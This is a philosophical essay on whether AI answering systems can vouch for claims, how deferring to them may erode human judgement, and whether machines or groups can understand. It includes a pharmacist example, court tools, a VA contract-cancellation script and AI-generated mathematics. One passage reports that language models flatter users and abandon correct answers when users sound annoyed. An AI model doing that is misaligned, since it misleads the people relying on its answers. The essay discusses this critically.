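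In 2020 Freiman and Miller gave four reasons for the "quasi". Machines couldn't be playful. They couldn't depart from their scripts or switch easily between contexts. They made mistakes no person would make, as when a computer charged a driver 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol. And they had no moral worth. Answering systems have since dealt with scripts and contexts, and can make a passable joke. They still make odd mistakes, as Kelly and colleagues found with questions that people find easy. Freiman and Miller said they would have to rethink the idea if machines overcame these limits. But the lack of moral worth matters most here, and better conversation doesn't remove it.

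Ori Freiman has since proposed the term "AI-testimony". Bell doubts that such new terms help people answer the questions they care about. He would rather treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier for a particular purpose, while remembering that this is only a model. This is a sensible way to decide how far to rely on a system, since a pharmacist can ask about its record much as she would ask about a new colleague's. It is less useful when she wants someone to take back a false claim and explain it, because the system is unlike a colleague in that respect.

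Whether chatbots can make assertions is still debated. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think the idea deserves to be taken seriously but faces weighty objections. Neri Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that there are several conceptions of assertion, which machine output satisfies to different degrees. If so, the useful question is which parts of assertion a particular system can manage.

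### Reasons, sources and corrections

Current systems can do much of what Sam could ask of Penny. If the pharmacist asks why she can't give the two drugs together, the system will produce an explanation about the liver enzyme. Even if the explanation doesn't describe how the system reached its "no", she can check whether it is right about the enzyme and then defend the claim herself. This is useful, but it works by making her the one who answers for the claim.

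A pharmacist who consults an answering system can follow its citations to people who answer for the claims it repeats. Freiman and Miller describe a constable on patrol who wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty, and the reply that she is fine comes back the same way. Only Betty vouches for her health, while the others vouch only for passing the message on. A system that cites a drug trial is rather like the paperboy, and the researchers who ran the trial are like Betty. But if the paperboy had made up the reply, the constable could have told him off. If the system misreports the trial, the researchers aren't responsible, and the system doesn't answer for the error either, so the pharmacist has to check the trial report herself to find out whether the system reported it correctly.

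Correcting oneself is also part of keeping a commitment. A system that withdraws a claim when a user shows that it is wrong does what an honest speaker would do. But an honest speaker also sticks to a true claim when someone objects to it for a bad reason. Language models tend to flatter their users, and a system that abandons a correct "no" because the pharmacist sounds annoyed was not committed to it. Developers may well fix this. Within a conversation, it would be hard to tell a system that gave up its claims only for good reasons from a person who had given her word.

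### Sincerity, continuity and something to lose

The remaining difference might be sincerity. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a machine of the kind he imagined could make assertions only in an impoverished sense, because it couldn't decide to say something it didn't believe. If its output failed to match its internal state, it had broken down. Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler reply that designers can build insincerity in. A recorded voice may tell a caller that he is third in line because the designers think this number will keep him from hanging up. But the ability to lie can't be what makes someone answerable, because this system produces insincere speech and the caller's complaint is still against its designers. Honesty can't be either, since a liar has to answer for what he said as much as an honest man does.

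Continuity matters more, because if someone gives her word on Monday, her listeners need to be able to find her on Friday. A chatbot may have no record of Monday's conversation, and the company may have replaced the model since. Engineers could largely solve this by keeping a permanent log of each system's claims and making later versions consult it, which would also make mistakes easier to trace. But Sparrow and Flenady's filing cabinet could store the same log, and it would not be answerable for the contents.

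The remaining requirement is having something to lose. The pharmacist could lose her licence and the trust of her customers. Users can mark a chatbot's reply as bad, and its developers can use these marks to change the model. Like a penalty, this makes similar mistakes less likely, but recalibrating a clock does the same without penalising the clock. A penalty presumably has to be bad for the wrongdoer. Almotahari quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn", and whether anything could matter to a language model is at least as controversial as whether it has beliefs.

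The risk of loss can't be the whole explanation. A woman on her deathbed has little left to lose, but she can still give her word. Her family can rightly expect her to care whether what she says is true, and can resent her afterwards if she lied. This kind of accountability seems closer to what an answering system lacks. Its users can be angry about a false answer, but the system probably hasn't let them down in the way a person would have.

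### Whether the company can give its word instead

The company behind a system has a reputation and money to lose and will probably continue to exist, so it could try to supply the assurance itself. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a designer, manufacturer or regulator may vouch for a machine, and that others may then be justified in relying on it. Whoever vouches usually needs a way to tell whether the machine is working properly, and the standing to make that judgement, such as a good record or membership of a professional body. They don't always need a full explanation of how the machine works. They remain responsible for the quality of the output, and the community may later decide that relying on the machine was a mistake.

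The difficulty is that a company can't have examined each reply. Suppose it promises that its system answers 98% of questions about drug combinations correctly. If pharmacists ask 10,000 such questions, the company can keep its promise even though about 200 of the answers are wrong. A patient harmed by one of them can't say that the company broke its word, but a customer who falls ill from the baker's cake can say that the baker did. A regulator could make the figure more trustworthy by testing the system on drug combinations, but it would still be vouching for the success rate, not for the "no" on the pharmacist's screen.

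A company could go further and treat every reply as its own statement. Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. If a pharmacy chain offered a chatbot under its own name and promised to stand by the chatbot's replies, those replies might count as the chain's assertions, much as a press officer's statements count as her employer's. But a press officer usually knows what her employer wants to say, whereas the chain would be committing itself to statements that nobody there had read.

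Few companies want to answer for what their machines say. Providers of general answering systems commonly warn users that replies may be wrong and tell them to check important ones. People also qualify what they say. A neighbour might say she thinks the library closes early but isn't certain, and her listener knows to check that claim because she doesn't qualify everything she says. A standing warning applies equally to answers about the capital of France and the dose of a heart drug, so it doesn't help users tell a safe answer from a risky one.

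Such a notice makes it hard to claim that the company vouched for a particular reply, but it is less clear whether the notice frees the company from every expectation. According to Freiman and Miller, designers make machine output resemble testimony so that users will recognise what it is for and how to judge it. A company that benefits when people treat replies as answers can't consistently claim that nobody should expect them to be true. This doesn't settle who should pay when a reply causes harm, but the company at least owes its users an honest account of where its system tends to go wrong.

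A notice that tells users to check a machine's answers also makes them responsible for vouching for those answers, whether or not they can. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, define epistemic agency as including taking responsibility for how one arrives at knowledge. They describe a graduate student who has a language model draft the argument of a review article, refines the wording and submits it. The article reads well, but she struggles when asked to defend its main argument. By putting her name on the article, she has vouched to readers for an argument she can't properly defend.

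The pharmacist does something similar whenever she passes on a reply. Once she tells the patient that he can't have the new drug, he has her word for it, and he may ask her why. Sparrow and Flenady, drawing on the philosopher John McDowell, would say that "the machine said so" excuses her but doesn't justify her claim. She could justify it by explaining about the enzyme, or by describing how well the system has answered such questions. To do either, she needs to have learned more than the answer.

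## The view that delegating judgement weakens the person who delegates

The pharmacist can defend the system's "no" only as long as she remembers enough about liver enzymes to follow the explanation. If she stops working out such questions herself, she may lose the ability, a process called deskilling. Some philosophers worry about this more than about wrong answers, because it could happen even if every answer were right.

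### Two old complaints

Socrates tells an early version of this complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold Fowler, 1914). The Egyptian god Theuth shows King Thamus his inventions and promises that one of them, writing, will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that Theuth is too fond of his invention to judge it. He says people who trust writing will stop practising their memories, so it will remind them of things without helping them remember. They will also read a great deal without a teacher, and so seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant and hard to get along with.

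Socrates adds that a text is like a painting, which looks alive but stays silent when questioned. Lvovsky, in *The Speaking Kind; or Return of the Pharmakon*, observes that language models, by contrast, have the responsiveness Plato found in living speech, but denies that a knowing mind is behind it. This responsiveness makes them better teachers than scrolls, but it may also strengthen Thamus's complaint. A reader puzzled by a scroll had to think or find someone to ask, whereas the user of an answering system can request the next step.

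Phaedrus accuses Socrates of making up Egyptian stories, and Socrates replies that people in the old days would listen to an oak or a rock as long as it told the truth. Thamus, the king in Socrates' story, could agree that a truthful oak is worth listening to and still object to writing, because his complaint is about its effect on the people who rely on it.

In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He calls it self-incurred when a person has enough understanding but lacks the courage to use it, and he blames laziness and cowardice. If a man has a book to understand for him, a spiritual adviser to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet, he needn't make any effort so long as he can pay. A subscription to an answering system would fit this list. Kant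 also blames the guardians who warn people that walking unaided is dangerous, because he thinks people would learn to do it after a few falls.

Kant also knew that disuse damages judgement. Someone whose guardians never let him try to think for himself really is incapable of it, at least for the time being. Kant allows a person to postpone his own enlightenment for a while in matters he ought to know about, but not to give it up altogether, least of all on behalf of later generations.

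### The case for deferring

Hardwig argued, against Kant, that people who always think for themselves end up with worse beliefs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a more exact account of when to defer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that one person normally has authority over another if the other will probably act more successfully on the reasons that apply to him by following that person's directives than by weighing those reasons himself. The directive then replaces his own reasons instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski applies the same idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If someone conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out herself, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons.

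Raz argues that people do better to put their own reasons aside than to add them to those of a more reliable authority. Suppose the pharmacist and the system each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about drug combinations, and their errors are independent. She is right 80% of the time and the system is right 95% of the time. They will disagree about 230 questions, and the system will be right about 190 of these. If she always follows it, she gets 950 answers right. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which half, she gets only 875.

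To do better than 950, she would have to overrule the system only where she was more likely than it was to be right. Raz leaves some room for this, because a mistake can be clear without being large. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and one decimal fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the answer is wrong without redoing the sum. The pharmacist could reject a reply that confused two drugs with similar names in the same way. Jennifer Lackey objects to Zagzebski that someone who had put aside all her own reasons would have no way to recognise outrageous advice, and suggests treating experts as advisers instead of authorities. This is a good objection to deferring completely, but it only helps people who still have some reasons of their own.

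Raz also limits his principle to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Few people, for example, would let someone else choose their husband, even if that person were a more reliable judge.

### How sound decisions can add up to a loss

Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, asks in *The Death of Judgment?* what happens to people who follow a machine's advice for a whole career. The essay's abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement, so better models would not remove his worry. *The Human After the Reboot* similarly imagines an AI that never makes anything up, and suggests that the philosophical problem would probably only deepen.

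Smith accepts that deferring to such a machine is often rational, and that writers on authority have given strong reasons for it. But someone who defers repeatedly over a career may lose the capacities on which meaningful human control depends. Kant's account, which attributes dependence to a lack of courage, doesn't fit this person, because her dependence comes from a series of sound decisions. Smith concludes that urging people to think for themselves won't end this dependence.

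The pharmacist's figures show how this could happen. On any given afternoon, she should follow the system, because a patient's safety matters more than her practice. Unlike someone who makes a small mistake each time they skip a run, she makes no mistake by doing so. Suppose that after twenty years she would get only 60% of the answers right by herself. She would then have even more reason to follow the system than when she began. Her results would not reveal the decline, because she would still get 950 answers out of 1,000 right by following the system. The loss would show only when the system was down or made an error that she would once have noticed.

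This is an argument about what could happen, and only experiments can establish how much skill people actually lose. Smith's reading of Kant is also a little narrow, since Kant blamed laziness as well as cowardice, and some people do defer because it is less trouble. But Smith is right that courage would not help the conscientious pharmacist, who would get 75 more answers wrong if she overruled the system in half of their disagreements.

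Smith thinks institutions make the problem worse when they require a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. If the pharmacist has to fill in a form only when she overrides the system, she has a reason to agree with it even when she has doubts. De Gruyter's *Uncopyable?* describes a similar change, in which people start to treat a machine's output as a benchmark and so count any departure from it as an error.

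### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

Smith distinguishes two reasons to preserve human judgement. When someone decides his own affairs, he may weigh the value of taking part for himself. A man who enjoys planning his walking holidays can reasonably prefer his own route to a machine's better one, and another can reasonably take the machine's route and spend the evening reading.

A judge is in a different position because she decides for other people. Smith holds that the people affected have a claim to a decision by an answerable office. This claim belongs to the litigant, so the judge can't waive it to save time, or use it to justify ignoring a good machine because she likes making up her own mind. On this basis, Smith reconciles accuracy with judicial independence. A judge may use a machine's analysis, but she must adopt it as her own and not merely sign it.

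Kant's essay gives officials a looser rule. An army officer on duty must obey orders, and a clergyman may teach his church's doctrines without being fully convinced of them, so long as both are free to publish their criticisms. But both are carrying out instructions, whereas litigants go to a judge for her decision.

It is harder to say what adopting an analysis requires. In *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, the retired judge Kralik (2026) wants judges to read the key pleadings and evidence themselves, assess the law and the credibility of witnesses, and write the essential parts of their decisions. This may be stricter than Smith needs, since someone can adopt reasoning that she didn't write. Hills's account of understanding suggests another test, under which a judge has adopted an analysis if she could explain it without the draft in front of her, answer the losing side's best objection,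 and say which change in the facts would have changed the result. A judge who passed this test would probably also maintain her skills fairly well.

Some lawyers doubt that litigants have any such claim. Volokh (2019) argues that people should in principle accept software as a judge if it can regularly win opinion-writing competitions against human judges and can be protected against hacking, even though its opinions wouldn't stem from human judgement. A litigant who loses because a judge rejected a machine's better analysis may well agree.

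Cox (2026) finds fault with both sides. The need for explanations doesn't favour human judges, she argues, because those who are unsure what they ought to do often can't give the kind of explanation that people demand of machines. The claim that people are owed only a better decision assumes that everyone knows what "better" means, a problem Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss in a conversation about her article. Builders of a machine usually have to fix its objectives in advance, when those objectives may be what people disagree about.

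This affects how often Smith's case arises. Patients' health eventually shows whether a system gives better advice about drugs than a pharmacist does, but there is no evidence so clear about who gives better advice on which parent should have custody of a child. A judge may therefore seldom have good grounds to think that the machine is reliably better. When she does, Smith's claim about answerability still holds despite Cox's point about explanations, because a litigant can appeal against a judge who explains herself badly, or complain about her, and she has to respond in her own name.

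### Systems that settle what gets asked

Smith also warns that a system that prepares the record can settle, before any official exercises judgement, which questions come up. People can't detect this by reviewing outcomes. The legal newspaper Daily Journal describes a program called Learned Hand that some judges already use. They upload the documents in a case, and the program maps the issues, structures the arguments, identifies the disputed facts and drafts a tentative ruling. Court officials stress that judges must review and edit the drafts.

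Suppose a tenant argues at length that her landlord gave her too little notice, and mentions once, on page 40, that he evicted her because she had complained about the damp. If the program leaves the complaint out of its map, the judge may decide the question of notice perfectly and edit every sentence of the draft without discovering the omission. Someone who later checks a sample of the judge's rulings will find correct answers to the questions the judge considered. Walton makes the related point in *The Decision No One Authored* that a person can have the power to override a system and remain answerable for the outcome without ever judging the terms on which the decision depends.

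Human clerks leave things out too, but a judge can ask her clerk what he left out and why. The clerk in the next courtroom will probably leave out something else, whereas one program might omit the same kind of argument in every court that uses it.

Palfrey (2026), in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, is confident that AI cannot decide which questions are worth asking. Even if he is right, this offers little protection, because a program can leave out a question without deciding that it is unimportant.

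### How much judgement, and how much control

These cases suggest that it matters exactly what someone hands over. In *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*, Mühlhoff (2026) summarises his classification of language model uses by how much judgement users delegate and how much epistemic control they keep, including control over the information on which the result depends. He looks at concrete prompts and workflows because uses that look alike on the screen can differ greatly in what the user hands over. He treats prompts as evidence of how users and systems divide the work.

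One of his two cases is automated grading. A teacher who uploads an essay to a system delegates very little judgement by asking it to mark spelling mistakes, but a lot by asking it for a grade. Matching a human examiner's grade isn't enough, according to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), which adopts the legal requirement that a grading method also apply a stated standard and justify its result. Even with written criteria, the teacher delegates some judgement, because somebody has to decide what the criteria mean in borderline cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model applying such criteria makes these decisions itself, while the result appears to follow directly from the criteria. It adds that researchers improve their categories by struggling with borderline cases. Teachers presumably improve their standards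 the same way.

The other case is the cancellation of public contracts. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, wrote a script that had a language model label contracts "munchable", or suitable for cancellation, unless they directly supported patient care. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model was given only the first 10,000 characters of each document. It listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth thousands. It flagged internet services for cancellation. It also flagged a contract to maintain the lifts that staff use to move patients, although it had found none of the details it was supposed to extract from that contract.

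Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, but he gave the reviewers a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and many people at the department told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Giving the model whole documents would have prevented some of the errors. However, the prompt didn't define essential medical services, so even a more accurate model would have had to decide what counted as one.

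Mühlhoff's scheme could place three of the pharmacist's possible uses as follows.

| What she does | Judgement she delegates | Control she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how one drug affects the enzyme that clears another, then decides what to do | Very little | A good deal, because she can check the explanation against her training and reference books |
| Asks whether she may give both drugs, and acts on the reply | Nearly all | Hardly any, unless she asks for the reason and checks it |
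| Asks for a five-line summary of a patient's long medical history, then decides for herself | More than it seems, because the system chooses what is relevant | Hardly any, unless she reads the history |

Asking for an explanation is the safest of these. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, likewise does not count explanations that users will apply themselves as disempowering. The summary is the most likely to mislead her. She rightly feels that she made the decision, but like the judge with the tenant's case, she may never have seen the fact that mattered.

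Mühlhoff mainly argues that people should use language models only as tools. He says users must keep control over the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. Otherwise delegation may become what he calls moral abdication. If he means this strictly, it seems too demanding. Hardwig's physicists had no such control over their colleagues' work, and the pharmacist has none over the trials behind her reference books. The rule is more plausible if it applies only to the judgements a person's role requires her to make.

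*Accountability for large language models in health care* proposes a more permissive standard, under which clinicians may delegate judgement to a clinical system only if its developers have evidence from the setting where clinicians will use it, clinicians have the time and authority to reject its output, and somebody has assigned responsibility for foreseeable failures in advance. These conditions are sensible, but on Smith's account a clinician with enough time and authority might no longer know what to reject.

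### Whether people have heard this before

One reply is that critics have said such things about every new tool. In *Tools, Judgment, and the Long Arc from Plato to AI*, arngrimr lists seven technologies that prompted such warnings, starting with writing. Thamus was probably right that people who write things down practise their memories less. But writing also preserved ideas, including his complaint, which survives because Plato wrote it down. It let people compare arguments and build on the work of strangers, and these benefits outweighed the loss of memory.

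This is a good answer to the claim that losing a skill is always bad, but a weaker one to Smith. Someone who forgets a poem can usually tell that she has forgotten it, and can look it up. But people use judgement to decide whether to trust what they look up, so someone who loses it may not know that anything is missing. Perhaps every generation thinks that the ability it is losing is the special one. Still, the record of past alarms shows only that people can do without some abilities, which doesn't mean they can do without judgement.

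A related reply is that handing over mental work, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, frees people for harder judgements. This is part of Clark's optimism about hybrid thinking. Daily Journal's *The agentic referee* proposes such an arrangement for disputes over what evidence each side must disclose, and a single case can have hundreds of them. An AI would propose rulings and show both sides exactly what it had produced. The judge would use her independent judgement to decide only the points that either side objected to. The proposal excludes some of the most serious decisions.

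This arrangement respects Smith's principle fairly well. If the claim to an answerable decision belongs to the litigants, they can presumably waive it by not objecting, though a litigant without a good lawyer may not know what to object to. The arrangement does less to preserve the judge's skill. Unpopular Front's *Reason v. Rule* recalls Aristotle's view that young people can be good at geometry but can't have practical wisdom, which requires familiarity with many particular cases. A judge who has handled thousands of routine disputes may be excellent at the five remaining hard ones, but her successor won't have had that routine practice. The reply also assumes that people will keep some harder judgements, but Smith's machine may be better at those too.

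The third reply is that autonomy doesn't require people to work everything out for themselves. Zagzebski thinks that someone who defers for good reasons still governs herself, because she herself conscientiously judged that the authority would serve her better. On this view, a patient who chooses a surgeon carefully and follows her advice is as autonomous as one who reads surgical journals. This largely answers Smith where a person's own affairs are concerned, since Smith already lets people decide for themselves how much taking part is worth.

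But choosing well whom to trust is also a skill. The pharmacist can judge an answering system by its record without knowing much about enzymes, just as she might judge a surgeon, but somebody has to compile that record without simply asking the system. CFA Institute summarises work by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) in which widespread reliance on automated recommendations can leave a society less able to create knowledge, which is close to what Hila fears. Relying on the recommendations may then be sensible for each person but leave nobody able to check whether it still is. Zagzebski's reply also doesn't settle what a judge should do, because the judge's deference may be autonomous, but the litigant still has a claim to the judge's own decision.

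A better answer to the loss of skill is that people can practise judging without acting on their own judgements. Raz's principle concerns what the pharmacist should do, and she remains free to think about the case herself. Her employer could hide the system's reply to one question in twenty until she had recorded her own, and then let her follow the system as usual. Patients would wait slightly longer but would otherwise be no worse off, and the records would show any decline in her answers.

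The chain would have to pay for the time, which fits Smith's conclusion that preserving judgement is a problem of institutional design. He also expects the benefits to become harder to measure as machines improve. A system that is right 95% of the time gets 50 questions in 1,000 wrong, and a pharmacist who is right 80% of the time would answer 40 of those correctly. A system that is right 99% of the time gets only ten wrong, of which she would answer eight correctly, and her training costs as much as before.

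## Whether understanding can exist in a machine or a group when no person has it

If pharmacists gradually forgot how drugs interact, the system they consult might still give correct answers and good explanations. Someone could then say the understanding had moved rather than disappeared. The five views divide first over whether understanding can move like this. Supporters of the extended mind thesis and of distributed cognition have no reason to confine understanding to one person's head. Pessimists about testimony think each person has to understand things for herself, so a machine's understanding would be no substitute. People who worry about deskilling would have less to fear if a machine could hold the understanding for everyone. Philosophers who deny that a machine can answer for its claims can leave the matter open, since the retired engineer understands his bridge but has no duty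 to explain it.

### What would count as evidence

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of work in philosophy, psychology and computer science, compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of past measurements. EQUATION calculates it as ½*gt*², where *g* is the strength of gravity and *t* the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76% of the test questions right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. An imaginary scientist, Dr Benchmark, thinks understanding consists at least partly of performance, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Her colleague Dr Decode treats performance as indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

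Chen and colleagues call Dr Decode's account model-based, because it makes understanding depend on what is inside the system. On an ability-based account, such as Hills's, understanding depends on what the system can do. The two accounts may differ less than the example suggests. The philosopher James Woodward links understanding to questions about what would happen if things were different. Suppose someone asks how far an object would fall in three seconds on the Moon. With the Moon's value for *g*, EQUATION gives 7.3 metres instead of 44.1, whereas LOOK-UP has no table for the Moon. So a scientist who cares only about abilities can also prefer EQUATION, if she tests more than the cases in the table.

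Real systems can also score well without a coherent model. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* describes an AI model that Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time. But when the researchers tried to reconstruct the map that these routes implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal journeys through a grid of right angles. They had trained this model only on directions, so the result doesn't show that general answering systems are equally incoherent. Vafa points out that language models can work out how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, which is presumably a new problem for them. But his study shows a way to test whether a high-scoring system has a coherent model. A pharmacist could similarly ask about the same two drugs in several ways and check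 whether the answers are consistent.

### Experience and contact with the world

Some philosophers think that neither abilities nor a good internal model would be enough for understanding. Chen and colleagues describe two requirements that an account might add. One is the right history, which connects the system to what it is supposed to understand, and the other is subjective experience.

The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. People assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain and perhaps regretted leaving an umbrella at home. Hilary Putnam's example of an ant supports a requirement of this kind. The ant happens to trace a line in the sand that looks like Winston Churchill, but most people would deny that it has made a picture of him, because it knows nothing about him. A language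 model differs somewhat from the ant, because the resemblance between its sentences about rain and people's isn't a coincidence. It learned from people who had been out in the rain. Its connection to rain is indirect, as a historian's is to the Battle of Hastings.

The argument that understanding requires experience is that imagining something seems to add to one's understanding of it. Someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this comparison gives her a deeper understanding or a different kind, which a being without consciousness could never have. The comparison might also be only a useful aid, since she could have worked out how many Earths would fit inside the Sun without it.

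These demands are most convincing for subjects like rain and pain, and much less convincing for mathematics. Prime numbers can't be touched, so mathematicians learn about them from definitions, examples and proofs, which a machine can have too. Mathematics is therefore a fair test of whether understanding can exist in a machine or a group when no person has it.

### A hundred readers of one proof

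Bird argued that a society can know something that none of its members has in mind. Understanding seems harder to divide among people, since it means grasping how things fit together. DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), describes Kenneth Boyd's distinction between two accounts of group understanding. On the deflationary account, a group understands something only if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, the group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand, so a group might understand something that no member does.

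Suppose a proof about whole numbers has a hundred parts, and a hundred readers have each mastered a different part. Each reader also knows which results her part uses from the others, and takes them on trust. If a visitor asks why part 37 treats even numbers separately, only the reader who mastered that part can tell him.

The visitor then asks whether the proof would still work for fractions. None of the readers knows, but each can check her own part. Ninety-eight report no problem. Reader 12 says her result fails for fractions, and reader 58 says a weaker version of hers still holds. The readers who rely on those two results check whether their own parts still work without the first and with the weaker version of the second, and so on through the proof. Eventually the group can say whether the proof works for fractions, though if it doesn't, the theorem might still be true for some other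 reason. Woodward had this sort of question in mind, and the group has answered it although no single reader could have.

Finally, the visitor asks what the main idea of the proof is, and whether it would also solve a related problem. The readers can't divide this question among themselves, because the answer isn't in any one part. No reader has mastered more than one part, so if the idea is that part 80 undoes what part 3 did, nobody is in a good position to notice. Somebody could collect a summary from every reader and spot the pattern, but then she would understand the proof in outline, and we wouldn't need to credit the group with an understanding that nobody has.

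The second question provides the best argument for group understanding. If understanding consists of abilities, and the group has an ability that none of its members has, it seems arbitrary to deny that the group understands. Sven Delarivière defends group understanding by starting from a convincing case, comparing it with an unconvincing one and asking what makes the difference. In this example, much of the difference comes from how the readers are organised. A hundred strangers who had each read one part and never spoke to each other could answer only the question about part 37.

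A critic could reply that the readers merely followed a procedure. John Searle's Chinese room is the classic example of answers without understanding. A man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by looking up suitable replies with a book of instructions. Some philosophers say that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand a word. By contrast, a reader who learned all hundred parts of the proof would probably begin to see its main idea. This suggests that the group does understand something, since its parts add up to understanding when they are in one head, but also that it lacks what she would gain by having them together. The group seems to understand the proof partially, well enough to repair it but not well enough to extend it.

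DuVall argues that a language model couldn't replace any of the readers, even on the inflationary account, because members of such a group must recognise that they depend on one another and a model can't. This requirement makes sense for the readers, who had to know whose results they were using and whom to tell when something changed. But they may have needed only an accurate record of these connections, which software can keep. If a system took over part 37 and answered every question about it as well as reader 37 had, the visitor would get the same answers.

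### Two human proofs that few people could follow

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using more than a thousand hours of computer time. They showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. The computer confirmed, case by case, that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. People can understand this plan, but nobody could grasp why every one of the arrangements could be ruled out. In that respect the proof resembles LOOK-UP more than EQUATION.

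Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that few of them seriously doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought the real purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes him making a similar point: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

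Thurston's evidence came partly from his own career. As a young man he proved one result after another about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were hard for outsiders to follow, and mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the field because he was solving its open problems. He thought people left largely because he had given them theorems without the ways of thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching those ways of thinking, and that field grew. This is his own account of his influence, but a machine with thousands of proofs could have the effect he describes on a much larger scale.

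The classification of the finite simple groups was nearly a real case of a hundred readers. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite systems of symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which ran to more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced its completion in the early 1980s. But one large part had no complete published proof until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied one in two volumes of well over 1,000 pages. By then Gorenstein had died. Few young people had entered the field, because its great problem was supposedly solved, and the handful of experts who knew how the pieces fitted together were growing old. Some of them have spent decades writing a shorter proof that others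 could learn from. The journals had preserved the articles, but these were a poor guide to what was missing from the proof, so one had to ask an expert.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems or groups of results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve the exposition in future releases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The claimed results include full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

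Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a formal proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones by a simple rule. For example, if the list already contains "*n* is divisible by 4" and "if *n* is divisible by 4, then *n* is even", the next line may be "*n* is even". OpenAI's formal proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, which requires no understanding of what the proof is about.

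When a proof passes this check, its last line follows from the axioms, barring a fault in the checker, which is a stronger guarantee than a tired referee can give. But somebody still has to confirm that the last line is the statement mathematicians asked about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "some" instead of "every", the computer would accept a one-line proof, because 4 is 2 plus 2. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

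The check also doesn't establish that the accompanying paper describes the same proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician could study the paper carefully and learn nothing about the proof the computer checked.

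Lean also can't determine whether a result matters. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of a prize problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month before releasing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, observes that the committee mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the claims in ordinary language. The post also rejects the promoters' claim that the material solves half of the prize problem. A computer can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether the formal definitions capture what physicists care about.

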